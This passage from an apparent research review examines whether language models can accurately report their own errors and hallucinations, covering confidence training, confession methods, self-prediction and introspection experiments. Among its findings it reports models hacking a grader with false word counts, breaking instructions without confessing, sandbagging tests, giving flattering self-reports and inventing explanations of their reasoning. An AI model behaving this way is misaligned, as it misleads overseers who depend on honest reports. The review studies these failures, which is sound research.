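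This seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' success with judgements given in words, but the tasks differ. Their judge assessed one short answer that it had just processed. Obeso and colleagues' models had to return to one sentence in a long reply and give a single verdict on it, whereas the detector read the activations at each entity. Obeso and colleagues suggest that adding written reasoning to the training examples might help. For now, the result shows that even when training makes a signal readable to a detector, turning that signal into an accurate report may still be hard.

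### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

Reinforcement learning can reward a model's self-reports directly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state a confidence after every sentence. Their main target is faithful uncertainty, which means that the stated confidence matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, agreement between confidence and accuracy, and format.

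The new element is a second judgement. After a response, the model predicts what share of its stated confidences are faithful. The training program compares this prediction with the measured share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − measured share)²

If the response is more faithful than the average of its group, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 90% when the true figure is 60% gets Z = 0.91, so the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Among these responses, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model judged more accurately.

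The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They compared their method with standard reinforcement learning, without the multiplier. In the table, faithfulness is a refined version of the earlier measure, on which 1 is perfect. The Brier score compares the consistency of the model's answers with whether they are correct, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Share correct | Brier score |
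|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Metacognitive feedback had its largest advantage over standard training, 63%, with Qwen3. After standard training, the model's faithfulness rose to 0.75 on PopQA, the training dataset, but faithfulness was as low as 0.20 on another dataset. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen3 scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets, so it had learned something more general than how to hedge about PopQA questions. Liu and colleagues also report that the models' predictions of their own faithfulness improved throughout training.

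The multiplier may have helped for a simpler reason. Much of its effect is to give faithfulness more weight in the best responses, which could improve the result whatever the model learned about itself. Z is close to 1 unless the model's prediction is very far off, so the multiplier is close to 2. Even a gap of 0.7 between prediction and measurement leaves the multiplier at about 1.5.

The training target also limits what we can conclude from the result about hallucination, because a faithful model still states its consistent errors with confidence. In Llama 3.1, metacognitive feedback produced more faithful confidence than standard training but a worse Brier score (0.26 compared with 0.20). The model reported its consistency more accurately, but that consistency became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were correct.

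### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model's report on its answer separately from the answer itself. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking replies to a user, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. The model lists what its reply should have done, judges whether the reply did each of these things, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the reply. If the model cheats on a task and then admits to cheating, it can keep the reward for the task and earn another for the confession.

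In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of responses. Because this is a share of all responses, the model may have confessed to fewer than 95.6% of its violations. If it broke instructions in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

One experiment used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

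Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty may be the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more. In its confession, the model could try to fool the grader again, with the same 50% chance of success, or it could point to the line of code that cheats. Admitting the cheat earns more if the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time.

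They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When bad behaviour had occurred, the trained model was much more likely to list it as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when no bad behaviour had occurred. A general readiness to confess would have increased false confessions too, so the training seems to have made the reports more accurate. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its motive.

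The explanation for why confessions work fits deliberate cheating much better than hallucination. A model can find a fake word count by rereading its reply, but a false birthday looks the same as a true one. The grader for confessions doesn't use labels showing what really happened, so if neither the grader nor the model has the right date, a confession that calls the wrong date correct may still earn a high score.

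Yona, Geva and Matias conclude from OpenAI's research that the ability to confess does not transfer to hallucinations. The two posts support part of this. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues write that confessions fail more often when the model is confused than when it misbehaves intentionally. A hallucination is usually a mistake the model has not noticed, so confessions would probably miss many of them.

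But neither post shows that transfer fails. OpenAI lists hallucinations among the behaviours it tested and says the model is very likely to confess to these behaviours overall. Neither post discusses hallucinations separately or gives a confession rate for them, and the model could do well on average but poorly on one test. On this evidence, Yona and colleagues' reading is plausible but unproven.

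When the model writes a confession, it can draw on the activations it computed while writing the reply, which an outside monitor cannot do. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether this helps, but they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own replies with its confessions about another model's replies.

### Self-knowledge and general knowledge of AI

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made a similar comparison for other kinds of self-report. They studied nine kinds of behaviour in 12 models, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects. They measured the rate of each behaviour under different conditions, such as different academic subjects, and then asked the models to predict these rates.

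The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The last column covers how often a model answers correctly in different subjects, which is one of the nine behaviours.

| Source of the prediction | All nine behaviours | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
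| The model, asked about AI in general, with the same questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI systems in general, and other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour better than its own did. Frontier models showed no clear improvement. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more flattering answers, reporting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI system.

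Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy by subject was specific to a model. This left little for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of other models. The overlap agrees with Aijaz and colleagues' finding that one model's unknown facts predict another's. A chatbot that says it is weak on obscure dates may be right, but the statement is weak evidence that it has any information about whether the date it has just given is correct.

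Training improved some self-predictions, but only in the format used in training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 examples of predicting a property of its own next response, such as its second word. Its accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46% to 74%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 43%. But the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Fine-tuning on behaviour rates improved predictions of similar rates, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before fine-tuning.

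To explain this, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the activations producing the next response already contain its properties, so training only has to connect a property to the report. No single set of activations contains a rate across many situations, they suggest, so training can only teach the model the rate as another fact. If they are right, the failure of general self-descriptions is less discouraging for hallucination than it seems, because whether a particular answer is false concerns a single response. Training could then work by rerouting, connecting that information to a report wherever the activations contain it.

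Reinforcement learning may transfer better than fine-tuning on examples. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer several types of question about their own behaviour, including how likely they were to answer a question correctly and whether a change to a prompt would alter their answer. All three improved on datasets left out of training, and learning one type of question often helped with others. Fine-tuning on examples did not transfer reliably between types.

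These gains did not consistently amount to privileged access either. After training, the Qwen model could predict the Llama model's behaviour better than Llama itself could. Self-prediction did have an advantage in one comparison, between Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

### Invented accounts of one's own reasoning

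One way to test a model's explanation of its own behaviour is to change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the model's account. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple mathematics problem. When Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the addition would change their answers, both models answered no.

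Claude Opus 4.7 gave a plausible account of the same kind when it had to predict how often its code for a task would call any of a list of built-in functions. It put the probability at 92%, reasoning that the standard solution almost always uses the function "max". Its code called a listed function in one of five attempts. The account describes what programmers typically write, much as Blandfort and Pawar's models described AI systems in general.

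These predictions concern hypothetical behaviour, so they test invented explanations only indirectly. A model could mispredict the effect of an added statement and still accurately explain an answer it had just produced. But an explanation that leaves out something the answer depends on is wrong, even if it sounds sincere. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier research on whether models' explanations match the causes of their answers had mixed to negative results.

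A model can also correctly detect a change in its internal state but invent the details. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered models' activations along a direction for a concept such as "bread", told the models that this might happen, and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. In one condition, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting something in 63.8% of trials with an injection and 7.3% of trials without one, but it both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24.1% of the trials with one. The paper cites similar findings by Lederman and Mahowald, whose models could often tell that something was unusual but made up what it was.

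The equivalent for hallucination would be a model that correctly reports low confidence in a date but makes up the reason. Its confidence could be useful even if its explanation was not, so researchers need to test the two separately.

### An ability that appears during post-training

Macar and colleagues also traced when this ability to detect injections forms. The unmodified Gemma chat model detected injections in a minority of trials and never reported one that had not happened. The base model reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection, so it was not detecting the injections.

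The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, released versions from each stage of its training, so the researchers could test each stage separately. The base model and the version fine-tuned on examples could not tell whether an injection had occurred. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points. The researchers repeated this stage themselves with 5,000 preference pairs and got a difference of 14.4 points. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses did not produce the ability, and neither did DPO with shuffled preferences. The pairs covered ordinary subjects, and no single subject was necessary, so the ability was apparently a side effect of training on comparisons between good and bad responses.

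In Gemma, late features promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many weak features in earlier layers, which together suppress the late ones and allow the model to answer "Yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar arrangement, in which recognising a familiar name suppresses the model's default of not answering. Suppression of the strongest "No" feature was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training developed part of the mechanism. This is better evidence that training can form a new representation than any study of hallucination has provided, but it shows this only for some kind of self-monitoring.

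A single direction that makes the model more likely to say "Yes" cannot fully explain why it detects steering. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and steered from the first towards the second and then the opposite way. If a single direction were responsible, at most one of the two interventions could trigger a detection, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

The model could also detect much more than it normally reported. The researchers measured the 63.8% detection rate after removing the direction that controls refusals. Without this change, the rate at the same steering strength was 10.8%. In another experiment, they trained a single list of numbers and added it to one layer's activations on every prompt. This raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms. Most of the gain appeared to come from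 strengthening the existing mechanism, so that the model reported a signal it already had.

This result is far from showing that a model can recognise its own hallucinations. The researchers created the event the model had to detect by pushing its activations in a direction that nothing in the prompt would explain. An associated hallucination involves no such disturbance.

### Training on texts about hallucination

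Developers could also train a model on texts that describe how models invent facts and what happens inside them when they do. A search found no tests of whether this helps a model spot its own hallucinations.

The closest evidence concerns other beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports on models trained on synthetic documents that present invented facts as true. Llama 3.3 70B rated most of these documents as very likely written by a model, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Training on texts about hallucination could therefore probably change what a model says about itself, but that would not necessarily connect its statements to a signal of error. A model trained on many such texts might say that it often invents dates only because it had read that in them, which would be another generic self-description.

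Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, cited by Macar and colleagues, report a more encouraging result. When they added an accurate description of how introspection works to the prompt of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. The model's middle layers already contained a signal that its answers did not normally express, and the description seems to have helped bring it out. A description of hallucination might do the same where a signal exists, but it could not create one for false answers that look like true ones inside the model.
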